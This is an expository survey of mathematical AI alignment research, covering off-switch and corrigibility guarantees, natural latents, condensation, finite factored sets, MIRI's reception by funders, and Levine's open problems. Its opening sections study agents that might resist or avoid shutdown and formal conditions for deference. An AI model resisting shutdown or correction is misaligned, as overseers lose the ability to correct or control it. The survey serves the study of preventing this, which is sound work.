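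Thornley's agent is less exposed to this difficulty when every option leaves some chance of every length. It then ranks its options by expected utility, ignoring how likely each length is, so its preferences among them have no gaps to exploit. The difficulty remains when the agent can make a particular length certain. The reply therefore shows that incomplete preferences need not be self-defeating, but not that every rule for protecting them keeps an agent easy to shut down.

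### Recent guarantees and their assumptions

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returned to the off-switch game with an agent that maximises a weighted sum of five terms. The terms reward, from most to least heavily weighted, deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The weights must be set so that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer.

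For example, if the task is worth between −10 and 10, the weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy the theorem's conditions. Waiting scores +1 on deference and acting scores −1, so deference favours waiting by 2 × 43 = 86. Truthfulness, low impact and the task can together favour acting by at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so the agent waits.

Unlike the robot in the original game, this agent defers even if the human often errs or knows less than it does. But the theorem holds because the agent is rewarded directly for deferring, so the result depends heavily on how the terms are defined. As written, the off-switch term is always zero in the one-round game, because the definition counts every state that follows a human's "off" as a shutdown state, and so the switch always counts as working.

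Deference also doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the one-round conditions and still do more harm than good, for instance if the human approves harmful actions. A net benefit is guaranteed if the human switches the agent off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown does no harm on average.

Nayebi extends the guarantees to many rounds and to terms the agent has learned with some error, but the assumptions are severe. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight is first multiplied by the task's largest possible value. One margin is at most the weight on low impact, and the combined weights are more than 4.5 times that weight. The assumptions therefore require 9γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 0.1.

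The agent must therefore value a reward one step away less than a tenth as much as an immediate one, which is the impatience that Thornley associates with uselessness. The bound on the probability of failure also grows more than tenfold with each extra round. The guarantee of net benefit over many rounds holds only if there is no error, because with any error it would require the task's expected value to exceed its maximum.

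Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program would solve the halting problem, because for any given program one can build an agent that violates corrigibility exactly when that program halts. Checking only a fixed number of steps avoids this obstacle.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, studied a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness instead of shutdown. A defender and an attacker play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, and an AI gives advice. The attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. In that case the following can't all be true:

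- The advice always lets the defender compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker can't compute his.
- Both receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

An attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can tell which moves matter, and can then find his own best strategy by solving linear equations. Many processors can share that task efficiently, which computer scientists believe is impossible for solving the game from scratch. The theorem covers almost all games of this kind, but it applies only to exact best play and doesn't measure how much harm partial help would do.

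Partial help can be harmless when the players lack information rather than computing power. One example has four equally likely situations. If both players learn which one they are in, the defender is sure to win in two and the attacker in the other two, so the defender's average payoff is 1/2, the same as without advice. If the AI announces only the two situations that favour the defender, she wins in those and still averages 1/2 in the other two, so her overall average is 3/4.

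In games where the players' interests are not completely opposed, even a well-meaning AI can make things worse. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an AI can prove to the attacker that she is strong. The AI does so whenever she is strong, so when it stays silent, the attacker infers that she is weak and launches a major attack. Her average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. She would do better if the AI could commit to staying silent.

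### Who has taken up the problem

Decision theorists have mainly studied which preferences an agent should have. Thornley's paper in *Philosophical Studies* presents the shutdown problem as part of "constructive decision theory", the study of how we want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way. Incomplete preferences also have a history in economics, where Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962.

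The off-switch game relies on other ideas from economic theory, including the value of information, Bayesian games and signalling, but the people applying them to this problem have mostly been computer scientists. Nayebi (2026) presented the work on provable corrigibility at a machine ethics workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The original paper by Soares and colleagues also appeared at one of the association's workshops, in 2015.

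## When two models of the world share concepts

An AI system that is supposed to protect trees needs something in its model of the world that corresponds to a tree, but it may have learned to predict the world using quite different variables. Soares and Fallenstein listed this problem in 2014 as ontology identification. Recovering the system's world model from its behaviour doesn't solve the problem because, as Levine points out, the recovered model is still expressed in some particular set of variables. The question is whether a machine's variables determine a person's when their models make the same predictions.

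Two models of the world can make identical predictions with very different internal structures, so they need not share concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions that guarantee a translation between the concepts of two such models.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that explains how the two are connected. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

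- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. We can work it out from any sizeable region of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one region give us almost no information about the details of a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines it. In the exact case the proof is short:

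1. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals some function f(X₁) and also some function g(X₂).
2. Fix a value of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too.
3. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are always equal, and two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if they are constant.
4. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with a single value of Alice's.

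No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is fixed it can't vary with X₂. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must also be a function of X₂.

The theorem also holds approximately. Uncertainty here means entropy, the average number of bits needed to state a variable's value. If X₁ and X₂ share at most ε bits of information given Bob's latent, and each observation alone leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

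If Alice is a person and Bob a machine, the machine's variables contain the person's concept whenever that concept is natural. But the theorem doesn't identify the function that extracts it. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. And nothing guarantees that the things people care about, such as fairness, are natural latents.

### A coin tossed 1,000 times

Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let X₁ be the first 500 tosses and X₂ the next 500. The tosses are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy can't hold exactly, because 500 tosses reveal the bias only to within about 0.02. This is why *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* refers to a die's bias "to reasonable precision".

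The choice of precision involves a trade-off. The two halves share about 3.4 bits of information, and Alice can round the bias more or less finely:

| Alice's latent | Uncertainty about it after seeing one half | Information the halves still share, given it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the bias is above 1/2 | 0.06 bits | 2.5 bits |
| The bias, in intervals of 0.1 | 0.4 bits | 0.6 bits |
| The bias, in intervals of 0.05 | 0.9 bits | 0.2 bits |

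With intervals of 0.1, Alice's latent has an entropy of 3.3 bits. If Bob's latent fully explains the connection between the halves, it leaves at most about 0.9 of those bits undetermined. More tosses would allow finer rounding, but the trade-off would remain.

The result also depends on grouping the tosses. A single toss reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant if each toss counts as a separate observation.

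### What was already known

Statisticians have long used sufficient statistics, summaries that keep all the information in the data about some unknown quantity. For example, the number of heads in the first half of a series of coin flips keeps all the information in that half about the second. An exact natural latent is a sufficient statistic of each of two parts of the data for the other, and one can calculate it from either part.

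Information theory contains even more closely related work. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables as the entropy of the largest variable that each of them determines. In 1975 Aaron Wyner proposed another measure, based on the least information that makes the two variables independent. The information the variables share is always at least Gács and Körner's measure and at most Wyner's. An exact natural latent exists when all three are equal, so the exact theory mostly restates known results. Wentworth and Lorell add the question about translation, the proof that their conditions are necessary for it, and the error bounds.

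Gács and Körner's work also implies that exact natural latents are rare. Suppose X₁ is a fair random bit and X₂ is a copy with a 10% chance of error. All four combinations can occur, so only a constant can be computed from either bit alone, and a constant explains none of the correlation between them. Allowing approximate latents hardly helps. A constant leaves all 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. Using X₁ as the latent explains all of it, but X₂ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁.

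### Two prizes and a broken proof

The coin's exact bias meets a looser form of redundancy, in which someone who has seen half the tosses learns little more about the latent from the other half. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent "stochastic", and they call a latent "deterministic" if each observation determines it. For the exact bias, the second half adds about half a bit, however many tosses there are. The errors in mediation and the two redundancy conditions add up to 1 bit for the exact bias. For the bias in intervals of 0.1, they add up to about 1.5 bits under the stricter conditions.

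In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered 500 dollars for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one whose errors are larger by at most a moderate constant factor. In August they published their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the competition.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who had planned to enter, studied the proof instead. After about 20 hours, they found a step that could increase the errors without limit. In January 2026, they reported a numerical search of small cases in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The largest ratio they found between the best deterministic and the best stochastic errors was about 1.82.

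Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. Lean has checked it, and it covers all pairs of variables with finitely many values, but the constant is 1,771. Others soon reduced the constant to 96 and proved that it can't be below 1.948. Even 96 is too large to be useful for the coin, where it allows errors of 96 bits although the halves share only 3.4 bits. The theorem is useful mainly when the stochastic errors are tiny.

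In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered another 500 dollars for a proof that any two variables have a largest approximately redundant variable, one that includes the information in every other such variable. A reader sketched a counterexample made of many independent pairs of noisy bits. Each bit is approximately redundant on its own, but a variable that includes them all accumulates their errors.

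### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas people's concepts overlap and come in hierarchies. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation covers whole systems of latents. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of those questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

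In the formal theory, the questions are random variables and the notebooks are latents. Each latent has a scope, the set of questions it helps to answer, and the latents whose scopes include a question must together determine its answer. The score of a set of questions is the total entropy of the latents whose scopes overlap that set, counting only the entropy each latent adds to those with larger scopes. By Shannon's theory of information, this score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the score equals the joint entropy for every set of questions.

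Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen from two options on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Any two of the three words together contain 3 bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word.

| How the information is stored | Cost of asking about words 1 and 2 |
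|---|---|
| Each word separately, including its topic | 4 bits |
| The topic once for all three words, and each choice under its own word | 3 bits |
| The topic once for words 2 and 3 only, and word 1 separately | 4 bits |

Only the middle arrangement is perfect, because the others make the clerk fetch the topic twice.

Eisenstat's main theorem concerns two condensations of the same variables. If both are perfect, then for any set of questions, the latents whose scopes include the whole set jointly contain the same information in both condensations, though the two may divide it differently among their latents. If they are imperfect, the theorem limits how much they can disagree, depending on how far they are from perfect. The agreement between natural latents is a special case. In Kirchner's example, the topic is a natural latent of the three words, because each word reveals it and the words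 are independent given it.

A perfect condensation often doesn't exist, because every question must determine, on its own, every latent whose scope includes it. Suppose two of the variables are independent fair bits and a third records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so a latent that two of them each determine must be constant. The three bits therefore need separate latents, which total 3 bits, although 2 bits would be enough because any two of the variables determine the third.

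*Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes the requirement so that a latent need only be recoverable from enough of the questions in its scope. Even then, concepts may not match one to one. For example, a random walk, which moves up or down by one at each step, can be summarised by its position near the middle of the walk, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Slightly different dividing points would give different latents, a few of which would together approximately determine each of the original ones. Demski also objects that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. A clerk could fetch very little text and still need centuries to work out the answer.

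### Finite factored sets

In Kirchner's example, the topic comes before the words. Causal discovery, a field Judea Pearl helped found, infers this kind of order from patterns of independence among a given list of variables. In 2021, Garrabrant proposed finite factored sets as an alternative that doesn't need such a list.

A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds and a set of factors. Each factor sorts the worlds into groups, and choosing one group from every factor picks out exactly one world. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Variable X comes before variable Y if Y's history contains all the factors in X's history and at least one more.

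For example, a sender transmits a bit X that is 1 in 20% of cases, and noise flips it 10% of the time, regardless of its value. The receiver gets Y. The probabilities of X and Y alone fit an arrow from X to Y as well as one from Y to X. Let Z record whether X and Y differ. Z is independent of X but not of Y, since about 31% of received 1s are errors but only 3% of received 0s are.

1. X and Z are independent, so assume that their histories have no factor in common.
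2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history belongs to the history of Y or Z. It can't belong to Z's, so it belongs to Y's.
3. In the same way, Z's whole history is part of Y's.
4. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor, and this factor isn't in X's history. X therefore comes before Y.

The assumption in step 1 can fail. If the sender sent 0s and 1s equally often, Z would also be independent of Y, and the same argument would imply that Y comes before X. Pearl's methods need a similar assumption, called faithfulness, that independence isn't a coincidence.

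Pearl's methods would also find the right order if Z were on the list of variables, and in 2010 Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf had already used independent noise to tell cause from effect in discrete data. Garrabrant contributed a general framework that considers every variable one can define from the data. He also proved a counterpart of Pearl's main theorem about graphs. It relates the structure of the factors to the independences that hold in every distribution where the factors are independent. The framework's drawback is the number of variables to consider, which is 115,975 for only ten possible worlds. In 2024 Garrabrant, Eisenstat and colleagues developed the idea into a model of causes at several levels of detail, such as pixels and the objects they depict.

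### Do trained networks use such variables?

Wentworth and Lorell argue that networks with limited capacity should often learn natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains a connection. They also cite evidence that different networks develop similar internal representations.

Two theoretical results offer some explanation for that similarity. Ziyin and Chuang study deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices. They prove that a standard training method gives two such networks the same representation up to a rotation, even though most equally good solutions don't have this property. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate text. Under this assumption and further conditions, a language model's representations are approximately a linear function of the logarithms of those concepts' probabilities.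 Neither result shows that the variables satisfy mediation and redundancy.

Kirchner applied the condensation score to small language models, including GPT-2. He compared sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity through many features that are rarely active, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with seven known concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did better on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis did better on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder split that concept into many features.

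These scores rank methods of describing a network, but they don't test Eisenstat's theorem. Kirchner suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same scopes, but he had not yet done this.

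## How mathematicians, journals and funders have received the work

In 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's mathematics as part of a funding decision, and published most of them. These reviews are some of the most detailed evidence of how outsiders see the area as a whole.

### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as anonymous reviewers. Its technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei also took part. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the foundation, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. MIRI supplied five results from the previous 18 months.

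| Result | Subject | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Proofs about a proof system, carried out inside that system | Impressive. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project at once |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that come to respect logical relationships | Clearly written, but neither outside reviewer found it very interesting |
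| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Forecasting when answers arrive later and later | Gaps in the proof. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could get the main results in a day or two |
| "Optimal Predictors" | A Bayesian notion of approximation, by Kosoy | Very mixed |
| Logical induction | Prices for unproved sentences | Only Christiano and Dewey assessed it, because MIRI had not written it up and asked for confidentiality |

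In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one adviser rated the first paper "fairly typical" of safety research and another rated it "less promising than usual". Neither the second nor the third paper received a rating above "no special claim to relevance". The reviewers gave no numerical scores.

One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" could not see why its conditions were the right ones. The algorithm took doubly exponential time, and the reviewer suspected that no program could compute how close the algorithm's current answer was to its final one. Logical induction has much the same weakness, since there is no computable bound on how long it takes to learn a theorem.

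The complaints about the paper on delays were more specific. One step used a bound on the probability that a sum exceeds a fixed number M, but replaced M with the random sum itself. A sum is always at least as large as itself, so the probability becomes 1, but the bound can be lower. The reviewer thought the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, then published clarifications.

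The same reviewer asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially with its past errors. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the paper contained a counterexample. Suppose the questions come in longer and longer batches, and one coin toss decides every answer in a batch. The best forecast is always 50%. But after a long batch of heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads has the best record, so the standard method confidently predicts heads for the next batch.

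Open Philanthropy described the work overall as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the first paper a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Its reasons for making a grant at all were that few people were qualified to judge the work, that MIRI had explained the alignment problem in depth when hardly anyone else did, and that MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

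The reviewed papers were a narrow sample of the field. At the foundation's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, partly because Christiano might have worked on the older papers. He had co-written the papers on FairBot, probabilities that describe themselves, and reflective oracles. The reviews therefore contain little on cooperation between programs or game theory.

### What MIRI replied

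MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Its main defence was that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction. The method in "Inductive Coherence" respects logical relationships between claims, and the method in the paper on delays learns statistical patterns such as the frequency of a digit of π. Soares granted that neither paper was compelling alone. The simple methods for the two aims didn't fit together, and the attempt to combine them produced logical induction, a better theory.

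Soares had also written down predictions before the reviews began. He gave the paper on delays an 8% chance of a "good" verdict from outsiders and "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance, so their poor reception did not surprise him. He gave the paper on HOL only 10%, but it did best. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. He expected the solution to the grain of truth problem to impress reviewers more than either the HOL paper or "Optimal Predictors", but it was not among the five results.

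In comments that Soares included, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected mathematical difficulty as a measure of progress. He thought a complicated proof often showed that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He expected that methods usable in a safe AI would probably have a simple core, about three paragraphs long, and that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." Simple definitions have sometimes mattered a great deal, and he gave Pearl's causal models as an example. But if good work looks unimpressive to outsiders, their lack of enthusiasm can't count against it, and MIRI needs some other way to show that it is making progress.

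### Reassessment and a change of course

Logical induction changed Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI's research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of 3.75 million dollars over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

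On balance, the advisers' opinions still left the foundation sceptical, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since made several others in AI safety. One expert's enthusiasm was enough to justify a speculative grant, but it is weak evidence that a field has accepted a theory.

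MIRI itself was already moving away from this research. According to its January 2024 strategy update, agent foundations became its focus in 2013, and a more engineering-heavy programme replaced it from 2017 to 2020. After several years of looking for alternatives, MIRI made policy and communications its priority. It explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development.

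At that point MIRI still supported some technical research, but its agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) reported that management had considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided that parting ways made the most sense. One reader thought independence might help the researchers raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

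The institute had concluded that there was too little time for this kind of work to produce useful results, not that the theorems were wrong. In doing so, it partly conceded the advisers' point about deep learning. The institute had started the work on these problems, and now that it has withdrawn, their survival depends more on whether others find them worth studying.

### Levine's invitation

In September 2026 the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine tried to recruit other mathematicians. Levine describes three attitudes mathematicians can take to AI. Artisanal mathematicians prove theorems by and for people, industrial mathematicians work with AI, and civic mathematicians choose problems for the good that solving them might do. One person can combine all three, and Levine asks readers to try the civic one.

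The invitation has four mathematical parts, so that readers can go straight to their own field. Each part explains at least one theorem and ends with open problems, eight in all:

| Field | Problem | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and game theory | 1. Quantitative bounded Löb | Given a short proof of "if P is provable, then P", how long might the shortest proof of P be? |
| Probability and causality | 2. Recovering world-models | How many sampled choices reveal what an agent believes about its environment? |
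| Algebra | 3. Superposition | When can a sparse autoencoder find the concepts that a network stores? |
| Algebra | 4. Training for interpretability | How much performance must a small network give up to keep its concepts separate? |
| Algebra | 5. Learned circuits | Which parts of a group's structure does a network use when it learns the group's multiplication table? |
| Analysis and geometry | 6. Geometric simplicity | Do the geometrically simplest networks for adding modulo p always use a method that people can read from the weights? |
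| Analysis and geometry | 7. Opposing staircases | As a network's error falls in steps, does a measure of its complexity rise in steps? |
| Analysis and geometry | 8. Generalisation | If two rules fit the training data, which one will the network follow elsewhere? |

The third problem concerns networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Five concepts can share a plane if their directions are 72° apart. When two neighbouring concepts are active, reading the first gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. Such errors are tolerable if few concepts are active at once. An autoencoder has to recover the directions from the network's activity alone, and it may merge two concepts that usually occur together.

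The eighth problem comes from a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and moves the coin in a small fraction of the training runs. The problem is to calculate the probability that a two-layer network learns "move right" when it should learn "go to the coin". This is open even for networks with two hidden units.

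Only the first problem comes directly from MIRI's original research. The second is close to the old aim of modelling a system's operators, but it grew out of work on causal inference. The eighth resembles the 2014 entry on ambiguity in training data, but it is about what a network will do with an ambiguity rather than how a system could notice one. The other five are about the inner workings of trained networks. Levine briefly discusses logical induction, natural latents and condensation but includes no problem on them, and none of the eight is about corrigibility or Newcomb's problem.

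The selection suggests which problems an outside mathematician finds ready to work on. Levine's problems usually come with a first case that someone could try immediately, such as a network with nine hidden units for addition modulo 5. Many entries on the 2014 list would need a definition before anyone could start on them.

#### Problems written overnight

The eight problems are part of a larger collection, the Math for AI Safety repository, which also holds research agendas and unpublished manuscripts. Language models wrote much of its initial content. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Anthropic's model Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the repository's first master list. The check also revealed the gap in Critch's proof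 of the bounded Löb theorem.

Levine announced the repository as a public hub, with more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas, and described it as a work in progress. Mario Brčić maintains a companion project, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas. It collects Lean proofs of results relevant to safety and includes verdicts on proposed solutions to the repository's problems.

The repository relies on a model's audit and its users' judgement to assess whether a statement matters for safety, because Lean can check only whether a proof establishes the statement. The repository is too new for anyone to know how many mathematicians will work on its problems.

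### Two other routes into mathematics

Some alignment research started from theorems that mathematicians already had. For example, in debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a complicated game of at most n moves. The judge can't examine every continuation, but can watch the two systems play one and check who won. If White can force a win, a perfect debater on White's side will always do so. Complexity theorists already knew that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A single argument that the judge can check covers only the class NP, which most complexity theorists believe is smaller. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen,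 Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols that let an honest debater succeed with polynomial computation, even if a dishonest opponent uses exponentially more. These theorems assume a judge who checks without mistakes, so they don't show that debate works with people.

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory from algebraic geometry and statistics to explain models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. In a model with two parameters a and b between −1 and 1, an error of a² + b² is below 0.0001 for only about 0.008% of settings. An error of a²b² is below 0.0001 for about 5.6% of them, because it is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly this share shrinks as the permitted error falls, and it is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Watanabe proved that after n examples a Bayesian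 learner's expected error is about λ/n, so the second model needs about half as many examples to reach the same error. Algebraic geometers already knew λ as the real log canonical threshold. Researchers now estimate it during training to detect when a network's internal structure changes, and Levine reports that related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model. But Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, and researchers don't yet know how far it applies to the gradient descent that trains real networks.

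In both cases, specialists could see from the start which established results the work used. The reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" had to judge a new definition as well as a theorem. Starting from an existing theory makes the mathematics easier to assess, though it doesn't make the research more relevant to safety.

### Money and meetings

Governments now fund some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with 15 million pounds, and invited proposals from fields including complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside 59 million pounds for Safeguarded AI, a programme in an area it calls "Mathematics for Safe AI". The programme originally aimed to combine mathematical models of the world with proofs that an AI system would stay within agreed limits of risk. By comparison, MIRI's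 whole budget in 2016 was about 2 million dollars. But these programmes support a much wider range of mathematics than MIRI's agenda did, so their size doesn't show how much support there is for agent foundations.

Levine also lists private funders, including Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Researchers also hold their own meetings. ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, took place in Berkeley in 2024, and ODYSSEY followed in 2025. The month-long Iliad Intensive teaches the theory to mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists.

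Some prominent mathematicians have begun to treat AI safety as their concern. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety. Levine thanks Tsimerman for conversations that inspired the invitation.

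That October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) makes ten main recommendations. The sixth is to form lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies for the purposes of discovery, human understanding and AI safety. It doesn't endorse any particular approach to AI safety.

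### Is the mathematics useful?

Acceptance by mathematicians would not show that the work makes AI safer. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers argued that "Inductive Coherence" is about how powerful a reasoner eventually becomes, while safety depends on what it does now. A reasoner that misses a pattern may be harmless if it knows how uncertain it is, but one that meets the paper's standard could be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct itself with more computation.

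The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which fixes a known fault in Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates are +1 and −1, it values the best action at 1. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using separate estimates to choose an action and to value it.

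Soares agreed that this was good research, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it anyway and thought a small nonprofit could add more by studying questions that didn't suit existing fields. He traced the disagreement to two broader ones. He thought that it would be very hard to align an AI system smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first.

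His positive case was very general. It started from a function that takes an AI system's next action and returns how good the world will be as a result. Choosing well means finding an action that makes this value large. The system needs a theory of logical uncertainty because it can't calculate the function exactly, and a decision theory to specify the right function. This explains why the two subjects are fundamental, but chess programs and language models choose outputs without a settled theory of either. The argument is incomplete without a reason to believe that the missing theory would prevent failures that testing and engineering would not.

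Another adviser was more sympathetic. If a learner considers a rich enough set of hypotheses, one of them may be true. The remaining errors would then come from limits on computation, and a theory of those errors would be valuable. But even a very large set can leave out the truth in some subtle way, so the adviser preferred to assume that the model is wrong and make the system robust to that. Infra-Bayesianism later pursued a version of this aim within the mathematical tradition.

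Events since 2016 have supported the critics on one important point, because the leading AI systems are built with deep learning, the case in which the advisers expected the agenda to help least. Soares hoped that basic research would redirect the field, and so far it hasn't. The success of deep learning doesn't refute his separate claim that alignment is very hard without a principled understanding.

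Levine makes a more modest case for mathematics. Before engineers train a system, someone has to define what it should do and decide how to measure success. A company might want its recommendations to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined and measure the time people spend on its site. The system could then score well by making people angry or addicted. Better definitions would help whatever kind of AI the company used. Levine also allows that, until there is a sound science of AI, the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems.

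### When proofs become cheap

AI has changed this debate by making proofs much easier to produce. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026).

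Open Philanthropy asked its outside reviewers how long it would take someone else to derive results like MIRI's. If an AI model can derive them in an hour, the answer hardly helps a reviewer distinguish an important theorem from a trivial one. Yudkowsky had rejected this measure for other reasons, and mathematicians are now moving away from it too. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) adopts Terence Tao's description of a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which explanation and new concepts matter more. Harvard CMSA recommends that universities give credit for new questions, conjectures and research directions, and give less weight to being first to prove a result.

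These changes could help a field whose researchers have often been better at posing questions than at proving hard theorems. But language models can also generate questions, as Levine's 200 pages show. The judgement to pick out the few that deserve attention remains scarce, and a field with many loosely defined problems could easily accumulate correct theorems about the wrong definitions.

When proofs are easy to produce, they can also expose a bad definition quickly. Someone who proposes a formal definition of corrigibility could ask a model to prove that an obviously dangerous agent satisfies it. For example, a short proof shows that the term meant to protect the off switch in Nayebi's one-round game is always zero. Such searches can rule out definitions, but a definition that survives may still not capture what people meant.

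AI models can help more with a problem that comes with a test. Levine's seventh problem is to extend the definition of the learning coefficient, which makes sense at a minimum of the error, to the plateaus where a network's training stalls. Levine suggests a candidate and proposes checking whether it rises each time the error drops. A model could calculate the candidate for simple networks and prove or refute the pattern. Researchers have not yet agreed on a comparable test for the question of what would follow if a fixed program gave a different output, so even if a model could prove any true theorem, they would not know which one to give it.
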